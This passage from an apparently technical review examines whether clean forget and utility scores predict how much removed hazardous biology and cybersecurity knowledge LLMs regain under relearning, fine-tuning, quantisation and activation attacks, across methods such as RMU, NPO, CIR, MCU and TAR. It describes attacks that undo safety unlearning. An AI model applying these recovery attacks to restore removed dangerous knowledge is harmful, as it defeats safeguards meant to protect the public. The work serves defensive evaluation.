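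Differences in how the methods were implemented may also confound the comparison. Following the original papers, Che and colleagues trained GradDiff, ELM and RR with LoRA and the other five methods without it. The three LoRA models have the three highest accuracies after tampering and some of the lowest clean accuracies. LoRA's small added matrices may suppress knowledge well but be easy to undo, or the pattern may be a coincidence, which is quite possible with three models. Either way, the negative slope in the table could come from the type of training rather than from anything about clean scores.

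The full set of 65 models would give a wider range, and Che and colleagues have published 64 of them. Their analysis mainly compares attacks with one another, but they also found a correlation of 0.64 between WMDP and a separate biology evaluation from the UK AI Security Institute. WMDP accuracy therefore accounts for only about 41% of the variation, even in another test of biology knowledge. The 65 checkpoints are also not independent, because neighbouring ones come from the same training run and resemble each other, as the researchers note when reporting their significance values.

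### Twelve methods under two kinds of fine-tuning

Fan and colleagues also unlearned WMDP's biology material from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but they compared twelve methods and kept two kinds of fine-tuning attack apart. The twelve fall into the families described earlier:

- **Methods that act on predictions:** GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, a version of NPO that no longer compares the model with its original self. NPO+SAM and NPO+IRM add training intended to make the unlearning harder to undo.
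- **Methods that act on activations:** RMU, RR, RMU+LAT and TAR.
- **Methods that teach substitute responses:** ELM, IDK+AP and DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the real answer.

The unrelated data covered school mathematics, sentiment classification, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The relearning attack did more damage than the attack with unrelated data, even though it processed only 400 examples compared with 8,000.

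Among methods without special protection, those that act on predictions generally held up best against relearning, but the order could reverse under unrelated fine-tuning. For example, NPO was less robust than RMU to unrelated fine-tuning when Fan and colleagues measured multiple-choice accuracy. DPO was the most robust of the substitute-response methods against unrelated fine-tuning but did not consistently keep that lead against relearning. In these results, the robustness ranking depends on the attack, so no clean score could match both orders.

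The clean ranking partly agrees with the relearning ranking if it counts only forgetting. The methods that act on predictions generally had the best forget scores, for both multiple-choice and written answers, and were generally the hardest to retrain. But the agreement disappeared when Fan and colleagues considered forgetting and utility together. The methods that act on activations then ranked first, followed by those that teach substitute responses, with the prediction-based methods last. Someone who chose a method by both clean scores, as the field usually recommends, would tend to reject the family that resisted relearning best.

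NPO and RMU scored almost the same on the WMDP questions, at 28% and 27%, but their MMLU scores were 46% and 60%. Which method had the higher accuracy after attack depended on the attack Fan and colleagues used.

Designing a method to resist attack helped more consistently than choosing a particular family of methods. NPO+SAM, which trains for robustness to small weight changes, and NPO+IRM, which trains for stability across other fine-tuning tasks, both improved on NPO under both attacks. TAR also improved on RMU under both attacks. RMU+LAT did not reliably improve on RMU, although its developers also designed it for robustness.

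Other evidence conflicts with these family results. In the student project described earlier, maths fine-tuning brought an RMU version of the same Llama model to 69.5% but an NPO version only to 49.3%, the reverse of the order Fan and colleagues found with unrelated data. GradDiff belongs to the family that generally resisted relearning in Fan and colleagues' tests, but Che and colleagues' version returned to 67%, the second-highest figure in their table. Che and colleagues reported the best result from several attacks, while Fan and colleagues used one fixed relearning recipe, and GradDiff may also have been applied more strongly in one study than in the other. Method names appear to predict recovery poorly unless the training settings and the attack are the same.

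### Compression as an attack

Fan and colleagues also tested quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. It uses no training data, so it can't teach the model anything, and it recovered no knowledge on WMDP. With 4-bit weights, NPO's WMDP score stayed at 28%. RMU's fell from 27% to 26%, while its MMLU score fell from 60% to 56%. RMU's slightly lower WMDP score came from this loss of general capability, not from better unlearning.

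The result was different on the books part of MUSE, a benchmark for removing the content of particular texts. NPO initially scored 2.1 for knowledge of the forgotten material, against 24.4 for RMU. After 4-bit quantisation, NPO's score rose to 30.3 and RMU's fell to 8.2, reversing their order. RMU's fall is weak evidence of better unlearning, because its knowledge of the material it was supposed to keep also fell, from 55.8 with 8-bit weights to 25.8 with 4-bit weights. NPO's rise is more informative, because rounding the weights was enough to recover a good deal of the forgotten knowledge despite a clean score close to zero.

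### How multiple-choice accuracy overstates success

Because the NPO and RMU models wrote broken answers, Fan and colleagues argue that multiple-choice accuracy gives a false sense of success even before an attack. They added two utility tests that require written output: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. NPO did about as well as RMU on a group of multiple-choice utility tests but much worse on these two. TAR also did markedly worse than RMU on them, so its extra resistance to tampering came with a loss of ability that multiple-choice tests only partly show.

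The usual pair of scores, WMDP and MMLU, can also make a method look worse than it is. DPO looked unimpressive on them because methods that teach substitute responses show less forgetting on multiple-choice questions, and its MMLU score was no better than those of the prediction-based methods. Researchers who looked only at these two scores had concluded that DPO offered no advantage, but its results on IFEval and GSM8K stayed close to the original model's.

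Their measure of forgetting in written answers also has a weakness. The prompt still showed the four options, and two worked examples taught the model to reply with a letter and the text of that option, so a fluent model with no relevant knowledge should be right about a quarter of the time. NPO's 2% and RMU's 16% are below that, which suggests broken output rather than especially thorough forgetting. ELM's 38% is above it, so some of the knowledge was probably still available without any attack.

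### Improving the clean score of a given method

Unlearning methods differ from one another in many ways at once. Yang and colleagues offer a somewhat better controlled comparison, because they improved the clean scores of existing methods by averaging weights. One of their procedures blends the original model with two unlearned versions and searches for the mixture that best balances forgetting and retention. On TOFU with Llama-3.2-3B, this raised GradDiff's combined clean score from 5.6 to 7.8.

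Yang and colleagues then tested averaged models with translated questions, adversarial prompts and relearning. They were broadly as robust as the ordinary tuned models. Under relearning, the averaged models sometimes did better and sometimes worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to ordinary tuning having unlearned either too much or too little. Averaging changes both utility and forgetting, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either score. Still, if a higher clean score reliably meant less recovery, such large improvements in clean scores should have moved the relearning results in one direction.

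## Controlled comparisons of models with matching clean scores

Published unlearning methods differ in many ways, so a better test of whether clean scores predict recovery is to compare two models whose clean scores are equal. A forecast based only on the clean forget score and the utility score would be the same for both models. If their accuracies differ widely after the same attack, the clean scores don't measure something important to recovery.

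This test works even when every model scores close to guessing, a condition that made the correlations between published methods hard to interpret. It also removes a problem with the recovery gap, because the gap and the post-attack accuracy always rank two models in the same order when their clean forget scores are the same.

Matched models can't show how useful clean scores are overall, however. Let A be post-attack accuracy and C the pair of clean scores. Across a pool of models, the variance of A splits into two parts:

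Var(A) = Var(E[A | C]) + E[Var(A | C)]

Let A be the knowledge a model recovers under attack and C its clean scores. Var(E[A | C]) is the variation in A that clean scores can predict, and E[Var(A | C)] is the variation that remains among models with identical clean scores. Matched comparisons measure only the remaining variation. If it is large, clean scores are not enough to predict recovery precisely, but they could still separate lightly unlearned models from heavily unlearned ones.

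### CIR and MCU

Some of the most closely matched models come from work on two related techniques. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) argue that most unlearning damages general features that many facts share, and that an attacker's fine-tuning then repairs those features. They found that making Llama-3.2-1B unlearn that Paris is the capital of France also made it unlearn, 84% as strongly, that Madrid is the capital of Spain.

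CIR filters each weight update so that it contains less of what facts have in common. The update to a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the activation entering the layer and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Sondej and Yang use principal component analysis to find the directions in which each kind of vector varies most. They remove the mean and the leading components from both vectors (24 components for activations and 36 for gradients), then multiply what remains.

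They apply CIR only to the MLP modules, where they believe a model stores most of its factual knowledge. Their forget loss, called MLP breaking, pushes the outputs of these modules on forget-set text to be at right angles to the original outputs. They stop training once the prediction error on Wikipedia text has risen by 0.1%.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* introduces minor component unlearning (MCU), which applies a similar filter to the loss instead of the update. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance in Llama-3.1-8B's activations on forget-set text, and unlearning mainly changed the activations along those components. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change but much less of the change along the minor components. The paper also derives this pattern from a simplified model of training.

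MCU therefore removes the dominant directions from an activation h before calculating the forget loss:

h′ = h − Σ ⟨h, vₖ⟩ vₖ, summed from k = 0 to K − 1

Here v₀ is the direction of the mean activation, the other vₖ are the leading principal components, and ⟨h, vₖ⟩ is how far h extends along vₖ. K is the number of directions removed. MCU can modify either RMU or MLP breaking, with or without CIR.

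The researchers tested this on 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions that Sondej and Yang had selected from WMDP. All have short answers, and Llama-3.1-8B did better than chance on each before unlearning. The relearning attack trained the unlearned model for 100 passes on 80% of the facts, with the other 20% held out for testing. The researchers smoothed the scores over ten passes and reported the peak. Their "accuracy" is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option, so a model that spreads its probability evenly scores 25%.

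### Two pairs with matched forgetting

The researchers' closest comparison is between MLP breaking with CIR and the same combination with MCU added. They saved a copy of each model after every pass through the forget set, attacked every copy, and compared copies with nearly the same clean forget score.

| Forget set | Method | Training steps | Wikipedia loss (original = 1) | Clean forget score (%) | After relearning (%) |
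|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | MLP breaking + CIR | 96 | 1.0001 | 23.6 | 38.9 |
| Cybersecurity | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 208 | 0.9991 | 23.9 | 32.6 |
| Biology | MLP breaking + CIR | 154 | 1.0007 | 23.2 | 29.6 |
| Biology | MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 231 | 1.0005 | 22.8 | 25.4 |

The clean forget scores in each pair differ by at most 0.4 points and the Wikipedia losses by at most 0.1%. After the attack, the MCU version scored 6.3 points lower on cybersecurity and 4.2 points lower on biology.

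The test sets contain only one fifth of the questions, about 41 for cybersecurity and 29 for biology, so the differences between the two models' scores amount to 2.6 and 1.2 questions. If a model gave every answer either full probability or none, a single cybersecurity score would have a standard error of 7 to 8 points. The true error is probably smaller, because the researchers averaged probabilities and tested both models on the same questions, but they give no error bars.

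The pairs also differ in training length. With MCU, the model needed more than twice as many steps to reach the same clean score on cybersecurity, and 50% more on biology. Longer training might have made the change harder to reverse regardless of which directions it used. So even if the differences are real, they support the claim that clean scores leave something out more strongly than the claim that the missing factor is minor components.

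The full results contain a much larger difference, between two models that combine CIR with SAM, the training for robustness to small weight changes. The one based on RMU scored 24.7% on cybersecurity and 64.4% on MMLU, and the one based on MLP breaking scored 26.2% and 65.3%. After relearning, their cybersecurity scores were 49.2% and 28.5%, a difference of more than eight questions out of 41. This pair is weaker evidence than a planned comparison because it stands out only once the results are known. On biology, the same two combinations finished within two points of each other, although the RMU version had lost considerably more general ability.

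### Better clean scores but more recovery

The MCU researchers ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. They kept K fixed and removed either the dominant directions, the components ranked K + 1 to 2K ("middle"), or random directions. All versions used MLP breaking with CIR.

| Forget set | Directions removed | MMLU (%) | Clean forget score (%) | After relearning (%) |
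|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity (K = 32) | Dominant (MCU) | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Cybersecurity (K = 32) | Middle | 65.1 | 19.6 | 36.9 |
| Cybersecurity (K = 32) | Random | 65.2 | 19.9 | 37.6 |
| Biology (K = 8) | Dominant (MCU) | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Biology (K = 8) | Middle | 64.6 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Biology (K = 8) | Random | 64.8 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

On cybersecurity, the MCU version recovered the least knowledge under attack, even though it has the lowest MMLU score and the highest clean forget score of the three versions. Ranking them by clean scores, with a lower forget score counted as better, would put the most resistant version last. The half-point spread in MMLU is too small to matter, but the clean forget scores differ by about six points.

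Removing middle or random directions seems to have had no effect. Without any removal, MLP breaking with CIR scored 65.0% on MMLU and 20.2% on the clean cybersecurity test, and it reached 37.2% after relearning. The two control versions scored almost the same. This makes it less likely that the lower recovery came merely from discarding part of the activations. On biology, the versions are nearly matched, with clean forget scores within 1.2 points of each other. MCU again recovered least, though by only about one question.

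The researchers also varied K. On biology, the results were as follows.

| K | MMLU (%) | Clean forget score (%) | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64.6 | 20.3 | 36.7 |
| 4 | 64.7 | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| 16 | 64.6 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| 32 | 64.7 | 25.6 | 24.2 |

The model with the lowest clean forget score had the highest accuracy after the attack, and the model with the highest clean score had the lowest. Across the five rows, the correlation between clean and post-attack scores is −0.69, but it depends on the K = 2 row. Without that row, the correlation is −0.20 and the remaining post-attack scores differ by less than one question, so these results do not show that low clean scores cause recovery. On cybersecurity, K made little difference to either score, with clean scores ranging from 24.8% to 26.1% and post-attack scores from 31.3% to 33.3%.

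Sondej and Yang found a related pattern within training runs. In 50 runs with variants of CIR on cybersecurity questions, they recorded accuracy when prediction error on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. They then continued unlearning and attacked the final models. The attack never raised accuracy above the recorded level. If this holds generally, a clean forget score from that point in training would be a better guide to recovery than the final score, because accuracy after an attack would not exceed it. But they chose the threshold by trial and error, as the highest for which the pattern held, so it needs a test on new runs.

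When CIR continued until the Wikipedia error had risen by 1% instead of 0.1%, the extra unlearning barely lowered post-attack accuracy, even though the model kept improving on a finer clean measure of forgetting. The probability that it would generate the hazardous answer was still falling after multiple-choice accuracy had reached chance.

### Scores below chance

Several of the models that recovered substantially had clean forget scores well below 25%. These models may retain information about the correct answers and use it to give those answers a low probability. This is an inference from the scores. A model with no information about the answers should average 25% if each letter is equally often correct and the wording contains no clues. A score reliably below that would require information about which option is right, so the unlearning would fail Deeb and Roger's definition of removal.

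However, the scores may not be reliably below chance (25%). The lowest cybersecurity score in the ablation, 19.6%, is 5.4 points below chance, but the standard error could be as high as 6.8 points on the 41 held-out questions, or 3.0 points on all 203. The evidence is stronger for a variant of MCU that removes the principal components but leaves the mean direction in place. Its clean biology score was 16.6%, 8.4 points below chance, and it recovered to 35.4%. The standard error is up to 8.0 points on 29 questions or 3.6 on all 144, so the shortfall is convincing only if the clean score comes from the full set.

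The wording of the questions is another possible explanation. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions, and their percentages imply that the longest option was correct for 12 of them. A model that knew nothing about cybersecurity and chose at random among the three shorter options would score (16/28) × (1/3), or 19%. Unlearning may therefore have made the model more likely to choose short or vague options.

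Fine-tuning could reverse such a preference without restoring any facts. The attack raised accuracy on 21 of the 28 questions. The longest option was correct for 11 of those 21 but for only one of the other seven. Some of the apparent recovery in these experiments may therefore be better guessing.

Models with low scores also don't reliably recover knowledge under attack. With K = 4, the biology model rose only from 21.4% to 24.3%. In the matched cybersecurity pair, both models started within 1.4 points of chance, but one recovered more. A below-chance score is a reason to check a model more carefully, for example by reordering the options, and shouldn't be treated as better forgetting than a score at chance.

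### Nearly identical outputs from different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, matched models far more closely, on the probabilities the models gave to every possible next token. They could do this because they trained small models from scratch, including some never exposed to the knowledge being unlearned.

In the language experiment, a model with 100 million parameters was trained on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. Korean was the ability to be removed, and the never-exposed model was trained only on the English tokens. The arithmetic experiment used models with 300 million parameters. The exposed model learned all four operations, while the never-exposed model learned only addition and subtraction.

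Lee and colleagues then trained two "students" to imitate the never-exposed model on both retain and forget data. One student started as the exposed model and the other started from random weights. The training minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) is the probability the never-exposed model assigns to token x, and Q(x) is the student's probability for the same token. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It fell close to zero for both students in both experiments.

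Finally, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both students and the never-exposed model on the forget data for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens in the Korean experiment and 2 million in the arithmetic experiment. The student that started from random weights relearned about as fast as the never-exposed model, and the student that started as the exposed model relearned much faster than both. This pattern held at all ten learning rates they tried and when they took the attacker's best result at each step.

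All three models gave almost the same outputs before the attack, so probably no clean score calculated from those outputs could have predicted the difference. That includes both multiple-choice accuracy and distribution-based measures such as Forget Quality. Since the never-exposed model faced the same attack, the student that learned faster must already have had something in its weights that helped. The main limitation is that the models were tiny and the forget sets covered broad abilities, so the result may not fully apply to individual facts in a large model.

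Lee and colleagues also tried the approach with ordinary unlearning. They unlearned a model with GradDiff, RMU or MaxEnt (which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly on the forget set), then trained a student from random weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs. The students relearned more slowly than the models they copied, even though training had given them the same behaviour.

Clean scores did seem to matter in one of these experiments, the one on arithmetic. The RMU model got only 62% of addition and subtraction problems right and still answered 6.8% of multiplication and division problems correctly, while the MaxEnt model scored 80% and 1.3%. The copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well, and Lee and colleagues suggest that the RMU model's poor clean scores were the reason. Poor clean scores can therefore be a useful warning, even if clean scores offer little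 assurance that a model will resist attack.

### Filtered pretraining data against later unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger models but matched the clean scores less exactly. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens. A blocklist flagged documents containing at least two terms associated with dual-use biology. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the pretraining data. A weaker version returned flagged documents to the last stage of training if a classifier labeled them harmless. For comparison, they applied representation rerouting, with and without latent adversarial training, to the model trained on unfiltered data.

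The filtered and rerouted models performed similarly on ordinary questions, and neither method affected general ability much. The rerouted models had slightly lower biology scores on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models had slightly lower scores when O'Brien and colleagues scored each answer separately. A developer using the standard multiple-choice test would have had a small reason to prefer rerouting.

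The 10,000-step fine-tuning attack made two passes over WMDP's biology papers. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times on each model, twice updating all the weights and twice using LoRA. They found that filtering withstood more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as existing safeguards added after pretraining. The imperfect match in clean scores is unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially as the less resistant models had slightly higher multiple-choice scores.

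In both this comparison and the student experiment, the model's history predicted resistance to fine-tuning better than its clean scores did. Lee and colleagues held outputs nearly constant and changed the starting weights, while O'Brien and colleagues changed whether the model had ever learned the material. An outside auditor, however, may not know a model's history.

### Other models and attacks

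MCU's advantage carried over to two other models of similar size, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Clean scores matched most closely on Qwen's cybersecurity questions, where MLP breaking with CIR scored 28.0% without MCU and 29.0% with it (MMLU scores were 75.7% and 75.8%). After relearning, the version without MCU reached 41.7% and the version with MCU reached 36.4%. On Gemma, the clean cybersecurity scores ranked the two versions correctly, even though both were near chance. The MCU version scored 22.4% before relearning and 24.3% after, compared with 26.3% and 30.3% for the version without MCU.

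The ranking of methods with similar clean scores can also change with the forget set. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports results with SAM in place of MCU, on top of MLP breaking and CIR. For Llama on the cybersecurity questions, the clean scores were 26.2% with SAM and 25.9% with MCU, and the model recovered less with SAM (28.5% against 31.6%). On the biology questions, it recovered more with SAM (31.4% against 26.4%). These differences are again only one or two questions, too few to show that either method is better.

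The MCU paper also tests an attack designed against its own method. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce its activations on 80% of the forget set. Someone who already had the original model would have no practical need for this attack, but it is a useful stress test. On cybersecurity, the attack raised the score of MLP breaking with CIR from 19.1% to 35.8%, and the score of the version with MCU from 25.8% to 28.7%. Both final scores are slightly below those after ordinary relearning, so the attack was no stronger than relearning on cybersecurity, although it was a little stronger on biology.

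Nobody has repeated the student experiment on a large model, which would require a version never exposed to the knowledge being removed. Lee and colleagues' closest attempt used Gemma-2-2B on WMDP. They unlearned the model, partly shrank its weights towards zero, and then trained it to recover its unlearned behaviour. This slowed relearning on biology and cybersecurity, but it lowered MMLU by almost five points, and other methods offered a similar balance between utility and resistance. Lee and colleagues suspect that too little training explains these results, since their recovery data amounted to 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

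The clearest evidence that the order can change with the attack comes from O'Brien and colleagues. When they perturbed hidden activations instead of fine-tuning, the model with rerouting and latent adversarial training resisted better than the filtered models on multiple-choice questions, but the filtered models resisted better when each answer was scored separately. The filtered models could also answer biology questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, but rerouting made this harder. Combining filtering with rerouting improved resistance to several attacks, but no model withstood fine-tuning when the passage was also supplied in the prompt.

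## Whether a larger loss of general ability buys resistance to relearning

A network may use the same weights for dangerous virology and ordinary biology. If so, a method that really removed the virology would also remove some of the biology. The models that best resist relearning should then be the ones that lost the most general ability, and a high MMLU score alongside a near-chance forget score would suggest that the hazardous knowledge can still be recovered.

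Li and colleagues' 2024 results give some support to the hypothesis that a larger loss of general ability makes a model more resistant to relearning, since unlearning lowered virology scores much more than college biology scores. But Sondej and Yang think unlearning mostly damages shared features, which fine-tuning then repairs. If they are right, unlearning that causes a larger loss of general ability is the kind that fails under attack.

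O'Brien and colleagues' models, which were trained on filtered data, never learned much dual-use biology, and their general ability barely suffered. Any unavoidable loss of general ability must therefore come from removing knowledge from a network that already has it, not from lacking the knowledge.

### GradDiff and TAR

TAR and GradDiff lost the most general ability of the models in Che and colleagues' comparison. TAR was also the most resistant, which makes it the best evidence for the hypothesis that losing more general ability makes a model more resistant to relearning. GradDiff is the best evidence against that hypothesis. All figures are out of 100.

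| Model | MMLU | AGIEval | MT-Bench | Clean WMDP biology | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 41 | 78 | 70 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 52 | 32 | 13 | 25 | 67 |
| TAR | 54 | 31 | 12 | 28 | 36 |

The two models match within two points on every utility measure and within three on the clean forget score. After tampering they are 31 points apart, far more than sampling error could produce with over a thousand questions. The size of the utility loss therefore can't explain why TAR resisted tampering. The two models may still be damaged in different ways, because MT-Bench scores of 12 and 13 are too near the bottom of the scale to show much about which model was worse off.

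Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" because the model's general ability was so poor. That seems a fair judgement of whether anyone would want to use the model. But GradDiff's general ability was just as poor, and it regained nearly all the unlearned knowledge, so poor general ability alone doesn't seem to explain TAR's robustness.

TAR's training is a more likely explanation. It repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, and Che and colleagues set that simulated attacker to 16 steps. Five of their nine fine-tuning attacks ran for 16 steps or fewer, and the longest for 50. The tests were thus fairly close to what TAR had practised against. Only one of the nine attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points, according to the text. (The benchmark table implies a maximum of 8 points, so the two may describe different checkpoints.)

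Other results suggest that TAR's resistance is narrower. Lee and colleagues note that TAR's developers reported a few attacks that fully restored the knowledge. They also tried to include TAR in their own experiments, but in the time they spent they could not find settings that kept a reasonable level of general ability. Fan and colleagues, however, found that TAR improved on RMU under both of their fine-tuning attacks, again with a marked loss on tasks that require written output. TAR repeatedly loses general ability, but nobody has shown that this loss produces its resistance.

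### Why a broken model can look robust

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to understand the question, recall the fact and match it to a letter. If unlearning destroys the first or last of these abilities, accuracy stays near 25% regardless of what knowledge remains in the weights. A short attack may then end while it is still repairing these abilities, before any remaining knowledge can raise accuracy. This may explain why the collapsed models in the TRIAGE evaluation regained little under attack.

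An evaluator can test whether general damage is hiding the target knowledge by first repairing the model. This means fine-tuning it on general text that contains nothing about the target subject, while regularly checking utility and accuracy on the target knowledge. If both recover together, the damage was hiding the knowledge. If utility recovers but target accuracy stays low, general damage did not cause the low score. The knowledge could still be suppressed in some other way, so the evaluator should then run a relearning attack. If utility never recovers, the test is inconclusive. If a never-exposed model exists, it should go through the same fine-tuning, because the repair may also improve guessing.

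The maths fine-tuning described earlier amounted to such a test for a different GradDiff model, whose general ability and biology score returned together.

Nobody appears to have published the equivalent for TAR, and Che and colleagues' benchmark table gives utility only before the attacks. But the TAR model scored 54% on MMLU, so it could evidently still answer multiple-choice questions, even though it could hardly hold a conversation. Trouble with the test format is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for its low biology score. The same applies to Che and colleagues' GradDiff model, which scored 52% on MMLU.

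### Cost and recovery across methods

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* has more comparisons. Its main results cover RMU and MLP breaking, each tested alone, with MCU, with CIR and with both. These figures are for cybersecurity on Llama-3.1-8B. The original model scored 65.1% on MMLU and 57.6% on the target questions. Wikipedia loss is the prediction error on Wikipedia text relative to the original model's.

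| Method | MMLU (%) | Wikipedia loss | After relearning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 1.207 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 1.202 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 1.006 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 1.006 | 43.3 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 1.132 | 55.8 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 1.105 | 52.0 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 1.001 | 37.2 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 1.001 | 31.6 |

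Plain RMU lost 12 points on MMLU and still returned to within three points of the original model's cybersecurity score. The most resistant model in the table lost less than half a point on MMLU.

If damage bought resistance, MMLU and post-attack accuracy would rise and fall together, giving a positive correlation. The paper reports no correlations, but they can be worked out from its rounded figures. For the eight rows above, with x as MMLU and y as accuracy after relearning:

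r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²] = −236.1 / √(254.7 × 565.9) ≈ −0.62

The sign is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The same calculation gives −0.46 for biology and −0.45 for Years, the dataset of 20th-century events. None of these correlations reaches a magnitude of 0.71, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with eight independent models. These eight are also not independent, because they combine the same few ingredients.

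CIR accounts for much of the pattern. The four models with CIR have the highest MMLU scores and the lowest accuracies after relearning, so any comparison that mixes models with and without it will associate a smaller loss of general ability with lower recovery. The paper's full results add gradient ascent (GA), NPO and versions with SAM, so nine or ten models per dataset remain when CIR is left out. The table below shows correlations with accuracy after relearning for both groups.

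| Models | Utility measure | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight main models | MMLU | −0.62 | −0.46 | −0.45 |
| Eight main models | Wikipedia loss | +0.77 | +0.85 | +0.81 |
| All models without CIR | MMLU | +0.52 | +0.36 | −0.21 |
| All models without CIR | Wikipedia loss | +0.31 | +0.88 | +0.45 |

(The lower two rows omit MLP breaking with SAM on cybersecurity and Years. The paper prints identical figures for it on both datasets, so at least one set is probably a copying error.)

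Without CIR, the MMLU correlations change sign on two of the three datasets, which gives the hypothesis some support. The cybersecurity correlation is weak evidence because the nine accuracies after relearning range only from 52.0% to 57.7%, a difference of about two questions on a held-out set of 41. The differences are larger on biology, where RMU and its variants without CIR scored lowest on MMLU and ended at about 49%, while GA and NPO, with and without SAM, ended between 62% and 69%.

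The results are different for Wikipedia loss. A higher loss means more damage, so the hypothesis predicts negative correlations, but all six are positive. GA raised the loss by about 50% on every dataset, yet it gave almost no resistance to relearning. On biology, the GA model reached 69.0% after relearning, compared with 64.0% for the original model. That five-point difference may not be meaningful, because the original model never went through the attack and there are only about 29 held-out questions.

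These data also make it hard to tell whether a loss of general ability causes resistance to relearning, because the researchers stopped each method at its own limit on Wikipedia loss. They chose the limits so that the clean forget score came near 25% while MMLU stayed reasonable. On cybersecurity, RMU needed Wikipedia loss to rise by about 20% to meet those conditions, while MLP breaking with CIR needed a rise of 0.1%. The utility columns therefore partly reflect how much unnecessary damage each method does to general ability while lowering the clean score.

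### Stronger settings of one method

To find out how increasing the strength of one unlearning method affects its robustness, researchers need a sweep, in which they vary one setting and attack every resulting model. A correlation across methods does not show this, because each method could become more robust as it did more damage to general ability, even if the methods that did the least damage were the most robust overall.

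One such sweep, in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025), found a trade-off between utility and resistance to relearning. The paper introduces PRISM, which trains for smoothness so that small disturbances affect the unlearned model less. A setting called ρ controls the size of the perturbations used in training. On the books part of MUSE, the lowest value, 0.001, already brought both memory scores to zero and kept utility relatively high, but did little to stop 100 steps of relearning. A value of 0.1 resisted better. Another smoothness setting, γ, behaved similarly, and the researchers preferred a moderate value that balanced resistance against utility. Someone choosing by clean scores would have picked the setting that resisted relearning least, because it already had perfect forgetting scores and higher utility.

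*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) instead found that once its method was working, pushing harder did not make the model more resistant to relearning. The method, margin calibration, has three settings: how hard to push against the forgotten answers (κ), how firmly to hold the model to its old behaviour, and the capacity of the added weights. With the default settings, the score after a relearning attack averaged 0.184 over five one-billion-parameter models, 0.255 below the baseline, where lower is better. Lowering κ and the capacity gave 0.178, and raising all three settings gave 0.199. Raising κ alone from 5 to 20 gave 0.224, the worst of these four results.

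CIR seems to level off in the same way, since Sondej and Yang's longer runs did ten times the damage but barely lowered accuracy after the attack. Results in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* allow a similar comparison, though its researchers don't make it. They attacked MLP breaking with CIR at an early checkpoint and again at the usual stopping point, where the Wikipedia loss had risen by 0.1%. On cybersecurity, the loss had risen by 0.01% at the early checkpoint, and accuracy after relearning was 38.9%, compared with 37.2% at the stopping point. On biology, the loss had already risen by 0.07% at the early checkpoint, and accuracy was 29.6%, compared with 29.7% at the stopping point.

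Unlearning methods also differ greatly in how much general ability the model loses as its clean forget score falls. Lee and colleagues tried to remove Korean from a small bilingual model, running GradDiff at eight learning rates. It raised the prediction error on Korean from 3.5 to between 31 and 35, while the error on English rose by only 1 to 3%. RMU raised the English error by 11% at its lowest learning rate and doubled it at its highest, yet the Korean error never passed 11.3. At the best setting Lee and colleagues found for each method, both models relearned Korean quickly, although GradDiff had barely reduced the model's English ability and RMU had reduced it considerably.

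These sweeps use different models, datasets and attacks, so they don't show how common each shape is. Che and colleagues' published checkpoints could help, because they were saved at successive stages of unlearning for each method. Plotting utility against post-attack accuracy across each method's checkpoints would separate the effect of unlearning strength from the effect of method, at least for one model and one subject.

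### Paying with compute

A developer can also damage a model on purpose and then repair it. Lee and colleagues call their version of this UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". It has three steps:

1. Unlearn the target ability with an ordinary method. In the main experiments this was MaxEnt.
2. Shrink all the weights towards zero and add random noise.
3. Train the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, until it regains 95% of that model's performance on the retain task or has been through the pretraining data once.

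The damage in the second step follows the formula:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

Here θ is the weights and N is random noise. The setting α ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which erases the old weights. The setting β scales the noise and mattered much less than α.

Lee and colleagues measured robustness on a scale set by two reference models, an ordinary unlearned one and one trained only on filtered data:

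robustness = (P_UNDO − P_unlearned) / (P_filtered − P_unlearned)

P is performance on the forget task after relearning. A value of 0 means UNDO added nothing to ordinary unlearning, and a value of 1 means the model was as hard to retrain as one that had never learned the task. Compute is expressed as a fraction of the steps needed to train the filtered model.

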